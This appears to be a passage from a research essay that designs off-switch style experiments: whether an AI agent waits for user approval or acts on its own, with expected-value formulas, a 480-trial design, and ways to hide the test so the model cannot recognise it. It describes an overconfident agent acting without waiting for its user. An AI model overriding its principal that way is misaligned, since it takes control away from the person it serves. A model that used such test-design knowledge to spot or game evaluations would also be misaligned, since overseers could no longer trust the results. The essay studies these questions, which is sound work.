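A large model has beliefs from training that the experimenter didn't choose and can't calculate. A version of the game with only two outcomes would make them easier to control. Suppose the reorganisation saves the user an hour with probability p and otherwise wastes one, and she decides correctly with probability r in either case. Waiting is worth p + r − 1 and acting is worth 2p − 1, so the agent should wait exactly when r is larger than p. If 70% of similar changes have saved time, it should wait for a user who is right 80% of the time but not for one who is right 60% of the time. An agent that overestimates p at 90% acts without waiting in both cases.

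This version also makes the time lost by waiting easy to interpret. If the user makes no errors, the gain from waiting is 1 − p, so the most time the agent accepts losing should equal the probability it assigns to harm. An exact agent would accept losing up to 0.3 hours, and the overconfident one up to 0.1.

A model that receives all the figures may simply calculate the answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected cost of acting before each decision. It then chose correctly in almost every case, including on a type of task it had never seen. When they removed the stated accuracy, the model made up figures, and its score fell to about 84%. Some trials must therefore make the model estimate p from raw evidence, such as the user's past reactions to similar changes, and r from a record of her decisions.

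The experimenter should ask about beliefs using a separate copy of the model with the same evidence, because asking how likely harm is could prompt the model to wait. A probe of the model's internal activity, like the one Tsvilodub and colleagues used on flight recommendations, would give a second measurement that doesn't depend on the model's answers. A few questions at the start should confirm that the model can correctly describe what the switch does, so that nobody mistakes confusion for compliance.

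The test must also begin earlier than most shutdown tests, with the model choosing whether to ask the user at all. The waiting option should be an ordinary part of the task, such as a button that sends a proposal to the user for approval, so that the test is harder to recognise.

A large model may fit more than one explanation. It might follow clear instructions and infer the user's wishes only when the instructions are vague. An experimenter can test for this by combining each of three instructions (to wait, to act, or neither) with each of two levels of uncertainty about the user's wishes. At 80 trials per condition, the six conditions require 480 trials. If uncertainty changes how often the model waits, but only when there is no instruction, then each explanation is right for different situations.
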